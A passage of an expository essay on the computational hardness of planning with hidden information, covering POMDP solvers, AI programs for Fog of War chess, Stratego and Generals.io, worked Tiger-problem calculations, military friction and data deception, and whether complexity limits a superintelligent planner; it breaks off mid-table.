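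When a search has no structure to exploit, Lov Grover's 1996 quantum algorithm needs about √N steps to search N possibilities, and no quantum algorithm can do substantially better. For a formula with 100 variables, this reduces 2¹⁰⁰ trials to about 2⁵⁰, but a formula with 200 variables still requires about 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

Ethan Bernstein and Umesh Vazirani showed in 1993 that every problem quantum computers can solve in polynomial time is in PSPACE. The probability of each result depends on a sum of positive, negative or complex numbers, one for each path the computation could take. An ordinary program can follow the paths one at a time, adding each number to a running total and reusing the same memory. Like the recursive program for POMDPs, it needs exponential time but only polynomial memory.

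Conformant and contingent planning lie outside PSPACE, so they are provably intractable for quantum computers too. POMDPs with a deadline are PSPACE-complete, so a quantum computer could solve them in polynomial time only if it could solve everything in PSPACE, which complexity theorists doubt. For the EXP- and NEXP-complete problems, the hierarchy theorems rule out deterministic polynomial-time programs, but do not by themselves rule out quantum computers, or even randomized programs with a small chance of error.

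Planning can also be harder when the planner controls a quantum system. Jennifer Barry, Daniel Barry and Scott Aaronson studied this case in *Quantum POMDPs* (2014). The planner chooses quantum operations and sees measurement results, and a quantum state replaces the belief. Deciding whether some policy earns at least a given reward is PSPACE-complete with a polynomial horizon and undecidable with an infinite one, as it is for an ordinary POMDP.

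The two models differ when the planner must reach a goal with probability 1. For an ordinary POMDP, an algorithm can decide whether the planner can do this by tracking the set of possible states. That set is not enough in a quantum system, because two paths to the same state can cancel, and whether they cancel completely depends on the exact numerical amplitude of each path. Barry, Barry and Aaronson proved that the quantum problem is undecidable.

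No known physical device can decide undecidable problems. An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, even if slowly, so quantum computers can't decide any additional problems. Proposals for more powerful machines generally require infinitely many steps in a finite time or measurements of unlimited precision. For example, the digits of a physical quantity could in principle encode the answer to every instance of the halting problem, but noise in any real instrument would hide all but the first few digits.

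## How well do planning programs do in practice?

Planning programs often find good plans for problems far too large for the exact methods behind the theorems. The worst-case bounds still apply to these programs, so each one fails on some problems. How a program represents its belief largely determines which ones.

### Rewriting a hidden state as known facts

*Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width* (Palacios and Geffner, 2014) solves conformant problems with a classical planner. It translates each fact into conditional statements such as "if the object started at location 1, it is now at location 3". The planner can always keep track of which of these statements it has established, so the translated problem has no hidden information.

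In one example, a robot has to bring an object to location 3 without seeing whether the object starts at location 1 or 2. The pick-up action works only when the robot is at the object's location. If the robot already holds the object, the same action drops it at the robot's current location.

| Action | If the object started at 1 | If the object started at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| start | at 1 | at 2 |
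| pick up at 1 | in the hand | at 2 |
| drop at 3 | at 3 | at 2 |
| pick up at 2 | at 3 | in the hand |
| drop at 3 | at 3 | at 3 |

The translated plan ends with a "merge" action, which adds the conclusion that the object is at location 3, because it is there in both cases, and changes nothing in the world. Without the first drop, the plan would fail because an object that started at location 1 would end up at location 2.

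A translation with one column for every possible starting state finds every conformant plan, but 20 independent unknown facts require more than a million columns. Palacios and Geffner use fewer columns because each goal usually depends on only part of what is unknown. Suppose ten packages are each in one of ten places. There are ten billion possible starting states, but whether a package arrives depends only on where that package started. The planner can therefore consider each package's ten places separately, which takes 100 columns.

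A problem's width depends on the uncertain statements in the description of the start, such as "package 1 is in one of these ten places" or "the valve is open or closed". A statement is relevant to a goal or an action's precondition if it could affect it. For each goal and precondition, we count the fewest relevant statements such that choosing one possibility from each settles all the other relevant ones. The width is the largest of these counts.

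The package problem has width 1, and so do 10 of the 15 families of test problems that Palacios and Geffner examined. Width grows when unknown facts interact. For example, if a robot that can hold one object at a time has to collect m objects from unknown places, the width is m, because each object's location affects whether the robot's hand is empty. When the problem is to add unknown binary numbers, the width equals the number of unknown digits.

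For a fixed width, the translation has polynomial size if the starting information has a suitable logical form. Conformant problems of fixed width with deterministic actions therefore lie in PSPACE, like classical planning. Since PSPACE and EXPSPACE differ, the width has to grow without limit in the hardest conformant problems. In Rintanen's proof, for example, whether the head is on the watched cell depends on every binary digit of an unknown number.

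A planner based on the compact translation did best in the conformant part of the 2006 International Planning Competition. The historical run times below are for the version with one column per starting state. POND and Conformant FF search through beliefs directly.

| Problem | Possible starting states | Translation | POND | Conformant FF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| add unknown binary digits | 18 | over 2 hours | 0.4 s | over 2 hours |
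| reach the centre of a grid from an unknown corner (size 24) | 4 | 0.7 s | over 2 hours | 321 s |
| the same, size 116 | 4 | 581 s | over 2 hours | over 2 hours |
| make 20 packages safe, any of which may hold a bomb | about 1 million | out of memory | 4,139 s | under 0.1 s |

Each program failed on a problem that another solved in less than a second. The number of starting states is a poor predictor of difficulty, since two of the three programs failed on the largest grid even when the robot had only four possible starting positions. Performance also depends on how the problem is described. On a sorting problem described by comparisons between pairs of entries, Palacios and Geffner's simplest translation handled up to 20 entries, while POND and Conformant FF handled no more than three. Even their width-1 translation failed on a shorter description of the same task, which records whether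 each entry is high or low.

### Planning only for beliefs that can arise

A POMDP has infinitely many beliefs, but most of them never occur. In the Tiger problem, a planner that starts with no information about where the tiger is and follows the best discounted policy reaches only five values for the probability that the tiger is behind the left-hand door: 0.03, 0.15, 0.5, 0.85 and 0.97.

Point-based solvers compute good actions only at beliefs that the planner can reach from its starting belief. A plan found at one belief also helps at others, because the average score of a fixed plan is a straight-line function of the belief, such as 10p − 100(1 − p) for opening the right-hand door. At any belief, the planner can achieve the average score given by the highest of these lines, so that score is a lower limit on the best possible. SARSOP, which Hanna Kurniawati, David Hsu and Wee Sun Lee published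 in 2008, also keeps an upper limit and uses the two limits to concentrate on beliefs that a nearly optimal policy would reach. *Motion Generation With Environmental Constraints* (Páll and Brock, 2021) describes point-based solvers as suitable for problems with few dimensions and discrete states, actions and observations.

Larger problems need a method that doesn't list the states. Sampling search represents the belief by a collection of possible worlds, for example 1,000 copies of the Tiger problem with the tiger on the left in 500 of them. After a "left" report, the program weights each copy by the probability of that report in that copy, then draws 1,000 new copies according to the weights. About 850 of the new copies have the tiger on the left. To choose an action, the program simulates many futures from randomly drawn copies and gives more simulations to the actions that have scored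 best so far. It searches again after each real observation, so it doesn't have to plan for histories that did not happen.

David Silver and Joel Veness published an early program of this kind, POMCP, in 2010 and used it to play Battleship on a ten-by-ten board, a problem with about 10¹⁸ states. DESPOT, from 2013, draws a limited number of scenarios in advance, each fixing the result of every chance event. With three actions, 100 possible observations and a search five steps deep, there are 300⁵, or about 2.4 trillion, possible histories of actions and observations. In any one scenario, however, a given sequence of actions leads to only one sequence of observations, so with 500 scenarios the search covers at most 3⁵ × 500 = 121,500 histories.

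POMCP and DESPOT ran their simulations mostly one after another. Hoerger, Sudrajat and Kurniawati (2025), in *Vectorized Online POMDP Planning*, introduced VOPP, one of the fastest current solvers, which runs up to 60,000 simulations at once on a graphics processor. Most solvers are difficult to run in parallel because they keep picking out the action with the highest estimated score, so each simulation has to wait for the results of others. VOPP instead chooses action a at belief b with a probability proportional to

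exp(η Ψ(b, a)),

where Ψ(b, a) is its current preference for the action and η is a constant. If the preferences in the Tiger problem were −1 for listening and −6.5 for opening a door, then with η = 1 it would simulate listening about 245 times as often.

On three test problems, VOPP was at least 20 times as efficient as HyP-DESPOT, previously the leading parallel solver, and on some of them it was more than 100 times as fast. It also did better than the best sequential solvers while using a thousandth of their planning budget. Graphics processors lose part of this advantage when simulated worlds develop in different ways. *Vec-QMDP* (2026), which presents a planner for self-driving cars that runs on ordinary processors, explains that when simulations in the same group take different branches of the program, a graphics processor runs the branches one after another.

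All these solvers need a model of the world to simulate. *VOiLA* (Hoerger, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) trains neural networks on simulated data to serve as the model, then plans with VOPP. A four-legged robot using this method found a target in an uncertain environment in all ten physical runs. A robot with a true success rate of 75% would still succeed in all ten runs about 6% of the time, so the result doesn't rule out frequent failures. In simulation, the method performed at least as well as two leading reinforcement-learning methods, which learn a policy by trial and error, and used less than a tenth of their training data.

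### Assuming a likely world and correcting the plan

A planner can avoid most of this work by assuming that the world is in one likely state, making a classical plan for that state, and planning again when an observation contradicts the assumption. However, it may act on a false assumption before any observation reveals the error. Huang and colleagues contrast two older programs that handle this risk differently. FF-Replan acts on its assumptions immediately, while the K-replanner also plans with assumptions but carries out an action only after verifying that its preconditions hold.

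Their system for lunar rovers combines the two rules and uses a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model, such as a language model) as the contingent planner. The rover assumes that the preconditions of a reversible action hold, because a mistake wastes only time. Before an irreversible action, such as pulling a module out of a live power unit, it makes the least demanding set of measurements that verifies every precondition. A separate program records each fact as true, false or undecided, and it changes this record only in response to measurements, not the foundation model's assertions or the base's inventory.

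Huang and colleagues tested the system on 16 kinds of maintenance and delivery missions. With reliable measurements, it took no hazardous actions in 21,000 simulated trials, while FF-Replan's rule led to hazardous actions in 7% of them. Verifying every precondition, as the K-replanner does, is slower, and the median run took 1.5 times as long as the fastest run on the same mission, compared with 1.1 times for the combined rule. In 21 runs of the complete robot software with unforeseen faults, the new system completed 20 missions, while conventional procedures written in advance completed none.

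The safety guarantee holds for any planner as long as the measurements are correct. The 21,000 trials are therefore evidence for the rule, but little evidence of how well foundation models plan with hidden information. The 20 completed missions are better evidence of planning ability, since the model had to work out repairs that nobody had written down. But they all come from one simulated base, where the available actions and their effects were fixed in advance.

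### Fog of War chess

Games provide stronger tests of planning under uncertainty because they have exact rules and expert human opponents. In Fog of War chess, players see only the squares their own pieces occupy or could move to. They get no warning of check, and the first to capture the enemy king wins. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) calculates that a player often has to consider as many as a million possible positions, and sometimes a billion.

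The player must also consider what the opponent thinks. Earlier poker programs took into account every situation the opponent might consider possible, every situation the opponent might think the player considers possible, and so on. In two-player Texas hold'em, that gives at most about 1.6 million combinations of cards. In Fog of War chess, the same reasoning can lead to 10¹⁸ positions. Zhang and Sandholm (2021), in *Subgame solving without common knowledge*, showed how to stop this reasoning early and built the first strong program for Fog of War chess.

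Their 2025 program, Obscuro, lists every position that fits its observations and randomly samples up to a few hundred of them. It builds a tree of possible continuations from these positions and computes an approximate equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side could improve on alone. It then extends the tree along the lines of play that these strategies make likely, and alternates between computing an equilibrium and extending the tree until its time runs out. To limit the tree, Obscuro leaves out a position if the player knows that the opponent knows that the player has ruled it out. It evaluates the positions at the ends of the tree with Stockfish, an engine for ordinary chess, in which both players see the whole board.

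Obscuro ran on consumer hardware. It scored 85% in 1,000 games against the 2021 program and won 97 of 100 completed games against people of varying strength. In August 2024 it played a 20-game match against the top-ranked human, with three minutes per player per game plus two seconds per move. Obscuro won 16 games and lost four.

### Stratego and Generals.io

A program cannot feasibly list every possible position in Stratego, a board wargame in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, because the opponent's pieces can have more than 10³³ arrangements. DeepMind (2022) concluded that tree search could not scale to the game. Its program DeepNash, which used no search, reached the top three on the largest online Stratego platform. DeepNash did not surpass the best humans, but in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the former world champion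 Vincent de Boer expected it to do very well at a world championship.

In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) made search work by training a neural network to sample likely arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces. Their program, Ataraxos, first played 163 million games against itself. One network learned to choose moves and predict results, and a second learned to predict the hidden pieces from what a player can see. In games after training, the second network proposes likely arrangements before each move, and the first plays out 1,000 continuations to a depth of 40 moves. Ataraxos then raises the probability of choosing the moves that did best. It averaged about 1.3 seconds per move, faster than human players.

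Training Ataraxos took 16 graphics processors for a week and another four for four days, or about 3,100 processor-hours. It cost a few thousand dollars, and the main training run used about a five-hundredth as much computation as DeepNash's. In 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, Ataraxos won 15, lost one and drew four. According to AtaraxosAI's archive of the games, *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, Niemeijer knew the program would not adapt to him and could look for weaknesses throughout the match. *Nature* published the result on 30 September 2026, as Zewe (2026) reports in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*.

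The same methods also set records in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. With five players, there are more than 5 × 10²⁷ possible deals. Hanabi is a decentralized POMDP, a kind of team problem that is NEXP-complete in general.

The newest result is for Generals.io, an online strategy game on a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells. Players see only their own territory and the cells next to it, and win by capturing the enemy's base. A public scoreboard shows each side's total land and troops. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent trained for seven days on four graphics processors, without human games and with a reward only for winning. It beat the two highest-rated humans 189–67 and 32–18. It also came first in ten consecutive weekly rankings, playing from a laptop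 at two moves per second.

This agent does not search and has no explicit belief. Its network receives the current view, some reminders of earlier observations, and the opponent's scoreboard totals over the last 512 steps. Part of the network still seems to track the enemy base's location. Straka and colleagues divided the map into 64 blocks and looked at turns when the agent had met the enemy but not yet seen the base. On 32% of them, this part of the network focused most strongly on the correct block, compared with 1.6% for a random guess. They did not establish whether the agent uses this information to choose its moves.

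| | Fog of War chess | Stratego | Generals.io |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is hidden | often up to 10⁶ positions, at most about 10⁹ in known cases | over 10³³ arrangements | enemy base, troops and territory on up to 529 cells |
| How it tracks the hidden state | complete list of positions | network that guesses the pieces | no explicit belief |
| Search during play | yes | yes | no |
| Training | none beyond a ready-made chess engine | about 3,100 processor-hours | about 670 processor-hours |
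| Score against the leading human | 16–4 | 15–1, with 4 draws | 189–67 |

### Why these wins do not contradict the theorems

Like ordinary chess, each of these games has a fixed size, so theorems about problems of growing size do not apply to it directly. For Barrage, a version of Stratego with eight pieces per side, Sokota and colleagues used the same techniques to build a separate program. It won all four of its 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players. This is good evidence that the techniques carry over to other games, but no single program yet plays every such game well.

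Beating people also does not require optimal play. With 16 seconds per move, Obscuro scored 52.3% over 10,000 games against a copy of itself with eight seconds. An optimal player would average at least 50% against any opponent, so the eight-second version must have played less than optimally. Each doubling of thinking time helped less than the one before. Going from a sixteenth to an eighth of a second raised Obscuro's Elo rating by about 45 points, while going from eight to 16 seconds raised it by about 16.

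In games with hidden information, even a perfect player has to take risks and will sometimes lose to a weaker one, so a program's losses alone don't prove that it plays imperfectly. The agent for Generals.io, for example, lost about 30% of its rated games against the strongest group of opponents, but a perfect player might not have lost fewer.

The games also have structure that the problems in the hardness proofs are designed to lack. A battle in Stratego reveals both pieces. In Fog of War chess, the number of possible positions can rise from hundreds to millions and fall back to hundreds within a few moves. Much of the uncertainty therefore disappears before it can accumulate, as it does in the problems with good sensors. In the hidden-clause problem, by contrast, the planner receives no information about the clause until it has made all its choices.

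Physical tasks also have structure that planners can use. Páll and Brock plan movements in which a robot deliberately touches its surroundings. When a robot arm slides along a surface until it meets an edge, the contact narrows down the arm's position, even if the initial estimate had a large error. Most planning methods avoid contact, so they miss this easy way to reduce uncertainty.

Planning programs also have an advantage in games because a computer can reproduce the rules exactly and run them very fast. Someone who played ten games of Stratego a day would need about 45,000 years to play as many as Ataraxos did in training. Sokota and colleagues limit their conclusion to problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed".

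### Where programs still fail

According to Zhang and Sandholm, no program has achieved strong play in Kriegspiel, an 1899 chess variant that hides more information than Fog of War chess. Obscuro relies on a complete list of possible positions and an engine for ordinary chess, and they expect neither to carry over directly to more complex games. Obscuro's shortcut for limiting the chain of beliefs can also discard positions that matter. They found the shortcut reliable in practice, but it has no guarantee.

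Ataraxos has a different weakness, which is that it assumes its opponent plays as it would. It relies on this assumption both to guess the hidden pieces and to predict future moves, so an opponent with very different habits could make both wrong. Sokota and colleagues trained the guessing network to be less sensitive to unfamiliar play, and the result against Niemeijer suggests that this worked against a human expert. Nobody has published an upper bound on how much a program built to exploit Ataraxos could win.

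Learning by trial and error can fail when success is rare. On full-sized maps of Generals.io, an untrained agent almost never finds the enemy's base, so it gets almost no signal about which moves were good. Straka and colleagues had to start training with the bases two to six cells apart and increase the distance in stages to 17–28 cells, but many real tasks have no easier version to start from.

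Sampling can also miss rare disasters. An event with a probability of one in a million turns up in only about 6% of searches that run 60,000 simulations. A planner can safely ignore such an event if little is at stake, but not if it means losing a spacecraft or an army. A program can simulate rare events more often than they really occur and correct the averages afterwards, but only if a person or another method has already identified which events to look for.

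## How much of the fog of war can computation remove?

A planner can do badly for two reasons when some information is hidden from it. It may not have found the best plan for the signals it will receive, or it may have found that plan and still know too little to do well. More computation can solve the first problem, which is the one the hardness theorems are about. The second requires more or better information.

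### Three planners with perfect plans

Suppose three planners face the same problem, and each has the best possible plan for what it can observe. Their average scores always come in this order:

blind ≤ partial observation ≤ full sight

A planner with sensors can ignore them and follow the blind plan, so its best score is at least as high. A planner that sees the state can use the sensor's known error rates to generate imitation signals, then follow the plan made for partial observation, so it can't do worse either. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) proves the same order by comparing the formulas that dynamic programming uses in the three cases. For a single decision with belief b, the comparison is

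maxₐ Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) ≤ Σₒ maxₐ Σₛ b(s) Pr(o | s) R(s, a) ≤ Σₛ b(s) maxₐ R(s, a).

The blind planner on the left picks one action for all cases. The middle planner picks an action for each signal o, and the right one picks an action for each state s. In a version of the Tiger problem with one free report before a door must be opened, the three values are −45, −6.5 and 10.

The cases rank differently by how hard these plans are to find. With a deadline and a table encoding, full sight is the only case in which planning is known to be easy. A planner that can't solve a hard POMDP can therefore still quickly compute the best score possible with full sight, which is an upper bound on what any plan for the POMDP can achieve. If its current plan scores close to that bound, it can stop searching.

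The current plan often falls well short of the upper limit on what any plan could achieve, because these limits tend to be loose, according to *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (2025). In one of the paper's examples, a planner gets a reward of 1 for guessing a hidden state correctly and can average at most 0.5. A standard estimate is calculated as if the planner will see the state after its next action. It therefore gives "wait, then guess" a value of γ, the discount factor, and can rank waiting above guessing even though waiting doesn't help.

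### The Tiger problem played once

The gap between partial and full sight is easy to calculate if the Tiger problem ends when a door opens and later points count in full. As before, each report subtracts 1 point and is 85% accurate, and one door is worth 10 points and the other −100. The planner has to open a door eventually. Kaelbling and colleagues calculate that opening one at random scores −45 on average.

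The planner only has to choose how far one side must lead in the reports before it stops listening.

| When the planner opens a door | Chance of meeting the tiger | Average number of reports | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| at once, without listening | 50% | 0 | −45 |
| at a lead of 1 | 15% | 1 | −7.50 |
| at a lead of 2 | 3.0% | 2.68 | 3.99 |
| at a lead of 3 | 0.55% | 4.24 | 5.16 |
| at a lead of 4 | 0.10% | 5.70 | 4.19 |
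| at once, with full sight | 0% | 0 | 10 |

With a lead of 3, the chance of choosing the wrong door is 0.15³ / (0.85³ + 0.15³), or about 0.0055. Each report moves the lead towards the truth by 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7 on average, so reaching a lead of 3 takes an average of 3 × (0.9945 − 0.0055) / 0.7 = 4.24 reports. The right door scores 10 points, the wrong door scores 110 fewer, and each report subtracts 1 point, so the average score is 10 − 110 × 0.0055 − 4.24, or about 5.16.

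No plan does better than this with the same sensor, so even unlimited computing power would not recover the remaining 4.84 points. The planner loses them because it can't see where the tiger is. Listening accounts for 4.24 points, and the times when the planner still meets the tiger account for 0.60.

A better sensor does raise the score.

| Accuracy of each report | Best lead to wait for | Best average score |
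|---|---|---|
| 75% | 4 | 0.85 |
| 85% | 3 | 5.16 |
| 95% | 2 | 7.49 |
| 100% | 1 | 9.00 |

A smaller deduction for each report also helps. If each report lost the planner 0.1 points instead of 1, a planner with the original 85% sensor would wait for a lead of 4 and average 9.32 points, more than it would with a perfect sensor and the 1-point deduction.

### Information that is present but out of reach

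Information theory has a general form of this limit. Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation*, apply it to AI assistants that have to infer what their users need, but the inequality holds for any planner. If S is the hidden state, H the history of observations and A the action chosen from that history, then

I(S; A) ≤ I(S; H),

where I measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. A better policy can use more of what H contains but can't add to it. In the Tiger problem, the tiger's position is worth 1 bit. A single report carries 0.39 bits at 85% accuracy and 0.71 bits at 95%. *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (2026) illustrates a related theorem with a grim joke: "Torturing an uninformed witness cannot give information about the crime!"

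The inequality applies to all the information in the history, including information no real planner could extract. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure of what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data, by which computation can create information. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) describes an earlier measure with the same property. Neither measure contradicts the inequality, because processing the data only makes information that was already there usable.

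Encrypted radio traffic shows the limits of both computation and information. Suppose an army encrypts a long message with a 128-bit key. Usually only one key turns the intercepted signal into readable text, so the signal determines the message, but trying every key would take about 3 × 10³⁸ attempts. More computing power or a better method could reveal the message. If the key is instead as long as the message, random and never reused, every message of that length fits the signal equally well, so no computation can recover the text.

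### What a clever planner can still do

There may be a lot to gain below the ceiling. In the one-round Tiger problem, a planner that always requests five reports, with a penalty for each, and follows the majority averages 2.07. That is the best average for any fixed number of reports. A planner with the same sensor averages 5.16 if it decides after each report whether to request another. The lunar rover described earlier saves measurements in a similar way.

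A planner can also infer more from the signals it already has, as the Generals.io agent seems to do when it tracks an enemy base it has not yet seen.

Sometimes the best way to learn something is to provoke a reaction. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (2026), Maurin recalls a night in January 2025 at a command post near Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine. Ukrainian soldiers were due to occupy a trench the next day, but the command post did not know whether it was still in friendly hands. The Ukrainians knew that Russian forces were listening to their radio, so Maurin radioed for help, pretending to be in the trench. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers and an unarmed third person, apparently a prisoner, coming out of a bunker to check. The drone had already been hovering over the trench, but it had shown nothing useful until the call gave the soldiers a reason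 to move.

Other plans work without the missing information. The searcher who checks pens 2, 3, 3 and 2 finds the submarine without learning its route. Such plans don't always exist and can be extremely hard to find, but where one exists, computation can replace a sensor.

### Watts on friction

The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz used the word "friction" for everything that makes real war different from war on paper. In an 1812 essay, he listed eight sources of friction, starting with insufficient knowledge of the enemy. By the 1990s, some American officers expected technology to remove most friction. Admiral William Owens thought that networks of sensors could track and classify most of the militarily relevant objects in a cube about 200 nautical miles on each side.

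In *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War* (2004), Watts, a retired US Air Force officer who had worked on the official survey of air power in the 1991 Gulf War, argues that friction has three causes that better equipment won't eliminate. People can absorb only so much information, especially under stress. The relevant information is scattered across places and times, so some of it is always out of reach. Combat is also nonlinear, so small differences can grow into large ones.

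Computation seems to help most with the first cause, because software can read far more reports than a tired staff can, at least where people are willing to hand over the work. The second cause is a lack of information, and the third makes a small lack of information matter more as time passes. If the error in a forecast doubles every hour, measurements a thousand times as precise extend the useful forecast by only about ten hours, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A faster computer working from the old measurements would not extend it at all if the forecast already used them fully.

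Watts's historical evidence is weaker than this argument. In the Gulf War, two prototype radar aircraft tracked vehicles over large areas, yet Watts judges that the winning side met about as much friction as the Germans did when they invaded France in May 1940. Watts concedes that nobody knows how to measure friction precisely, and the comparison rests on rough estimates of how quickly each side could decide and how many good options it had. Watts also argues that anyone who expects friction to disappear would have to overturn the second law of thermodynamics and Gödel's incompleteness theorems. At most, these show that some uncertainty must remain, which could be 5% or 95% of today's.

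Watts argues that outcomes depend on the difference between the two sides' friction, not on the total. A commander still in some fog can win if the enemy is in more. Watts adds that even perfect information is useless to a force with no good options left. The best result possible with full information can still be bad, as it would be if there were a tiger behind both doors.

### Drones and data analysis

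Since Watts wrote, observation has become much easier. Ukrainian and Russian troops launch thousands of drones at each other every day, as Hunder (2026) reports in *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare*, and drones can watch the battlefield constantly. Ukraine wants a single AI system to analyse data from the whole 1,200-kilometre front and recommend decisions at every level of command. Danylo Tsvok, who runs the defence ministry's AI centre, predicts that the side whose system has more data and interprets it better will gain the advantage. His job is to build such a system, so his forecast is not neutral, but he recognises both limits, having the data and making sense of it.

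The best figures concern the second. In *Beyond Targeting* (2026), Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a demonstration by the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps with the Maven Smart System, software that combines and analyses military data. A team of 20 did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. This hundredfold reduction in staff shows how much of the old difficulty lay in processing, but it doesn't measure how often the team identified targets correctly.

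Armed forces now use such systems in war. The Pentagon has reportedly used AI to recommend hundreds of targets in Iran, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. Its Maven system searches data from satellites, drones, social media and commercial data brokers. NATO declared its own version of Maven fully operational in August 2026, M.L.R. Smith notes in *Strategy and AI, Part I* (Military Strategy Magazine, 2026). Smith warns against confusing plentiful analysis with good judgement under uncertainty.

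The head of US special operations, Admiral Frank Bradley, credits AI models with helping to rescue an F-15 pilot from behind enemy lines in April, according to a second-hand account in InternetUA's *Військові США більше не знають, чому вірити* (2026). Cyber support and well-coordinated intelligence also contributed, so it's unclear from this case how much difference the AI models made.

### Decoys, jamming and false reports

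An enemy who can't hide can still mislead with decoys. Russia mixes armed drones with unarmed ones made of foam or wood, which carry a lens that makes them look armed on radar. Maurin cites media reports that decoys made up about half of some attacks. Each decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western surface-to-air interceptor costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. Ukraine responded with interceptor drones that cost about $2,500. At that price, a defender can afford to shoot at every drone without working out which ones are armed, so the decoys lose much of their value. Maurin, who runs a company that makes decoys, acknowledges that their effect on automated classifiers is still a hypothesis.

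A distant commander can't use a drone's camera if jamming stops the picture from arriving. Kunertova, writing for the Atlantic Council, argues that success in algorithmic warfare requires control of the electromagnetic spectrum. In the earlier example of the two mountain passes, better planning could not recover any of the points that the units lost without their radio link.

AI also makes falsehoods easier to produce. Tucker (2026) reports in *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* that US officials described the information environment as "much less transparent" than it used to be. According to InternetUA, Bradley said that AI-generated hoaxes had targeted even the admiral's own staff. Biddle (2025) reports in *Pentagon Document* that the United States itself wanted to acquire technology for AI-generated propaganda campaigns overseas.

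Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue in *The Data Is the Target* that as armies come to rely on data analysis, corrupting the data becomes a strategy in its own right. The Tiger problem illustrates the potential damage. Suppose an enemy inserts enough false reports to lower the sensor's accuracy from 85% to 75%. If the planner still assumes 85% and waits for a lead of 3, its average score falls from 5.16 to 0.50. If it uses the correct accuracy, it waits for a lead of 4 and averages 0.85. Accounting for the deception recovers only 0.35 of the 4.66 lost points, because most of the loss comes from having less accurate reports.

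If the enemy instead reverses every report, a planner that knows this can reverse them back and still average 5.16, while one that trusts them averages about −104. Detecting the deception now matters a great deal, but the planner can't do it from the reports alone. Three reports of "left" look the same whether the sensor is honest and the tiger is on the left, or the sensor is reversed and the tiger is on the right. The planner needs another source that it has reason to trust. *Anchoring Intelligence* (Krohley, 2025) similarly argues that the US military's AI platforms are only as good as their inputs.

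AI can introduce errors even without enemy interference. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, writes that AI improves commanders' awareness of the situation, but warns that it also fabricates information and misclassifies its inputs. People don't reliably catch such mistakes. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, cite research in which people in high-stakes settings accepted 60–80% of automated recommendations, even when these were demonstrably wrong. Gardner (2024), in *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War*, concludes that new sensors and computing in general seem to reduce some kinds of friction while amplifying others.

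Brittain-Hale and Soldaat also worry that deception and surprise become harder to recognise when many staffs use the same AI models. Agreement between such staffs can be much weaker evidence than it seems. If three independent reports place the tiger on the left, the probability that it is there is 99.5%, and opening the right-hand door gains about 9.4 points on average. If all three are copies of one report, the probability is only 85%, and opening the right-hand door loses 6.5 points on average.

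## Do the hardness results limit a superintelligent planner?

The hardness theorems apply to every planner that runs on a computer, so even a superintelligent one could not quickly find the best plan for every problem with hidden information. But the theorems don't determine how far such a planner could outperform people. Concluding that they keep it close to human level requires further assumptions, most of which are false or unproved for planning.

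### The argument for a limit

A lower bound in complexity theory applies to all algorithms, including those nobody has thought of yet. A planner can't escape it by learning from experience or rewriting its own code, because learning and rewriting are also steps of an algorithm. In *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, Raye counts optimal planning among the tasks with exponentially many possible solutions, and writes that if P ≠ NP, "that holds for every possible reasoner".

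Keith Adams (2026) builds on this point in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, arguing that because "intelligence" has no technical definition, predictions about what a superintelligence could do rest on intuition. Hardness has a precise meaning and applies to any solver. Adams expects hard problems to be so common in ordinary tasks that they will limit AIs as they limit people. For anyone who wants stronger protection, Adams suggests surrounding AI with barriers that it could get past only by solving a hard problem, as an eavesdropper must to break a cipher.

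Adams wrote the essay for Pebblebed, an investment firm, and it opposes heavy restrictions on AI, which could hurt investors. But the argument doesn't depend on who makes it, and planning with hidden information supports it better than Adams's own examples do. Adams's examples are NP-complete problems, such as finding the shortest tour of a list of cities, which are hard only if P ≠ NP. Conformant and contingent planning are intractable whether or not P = NP, and planning without a deadline is undecidable.

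The novelist Ramez Naam had made a related argument by February 2014, when Hertling (2014), in *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears*, published a rebuttal. In an updated version, Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, considers an AI that designs better AIs. Chemists now get trillions of times more computing power per dollar than in the 1950s, yet simulating molecules is still hard, because the work grows much faster than the size of the molecule. Suppose that the work of designing an intelligence grows with the square of its level. Naam calculates that an AI twice as intelligent as its builders could then design one 40% more intelligent than itself, which could improve on itself by only 19%, and so on. Each factor is the square root of the one before, so the total gain is

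2^(1/2) × 2^(1/4) × 2^(1/8) × … = 2.

The process would stop after one more doubling. But a problem that takes N² steps is in P, which complexity theorists regard as tractable. The hardness theorems therefore don't support Naam's conclusion, which comes from an assumption about diminishing returns.

### Gwern's reconstruction

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern Branwen restates arguments like these as a series of premises leading to the conclusion that AIs will have only small long-term effects on the world. The first premise lists POMDPs among the hard problems.

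| Premise | Gwern's objection |
|---|---|
| 1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces are hard, including POMDPs | The proofs concern exact and general solutions in the worst case, and an agent can usually settle for less |
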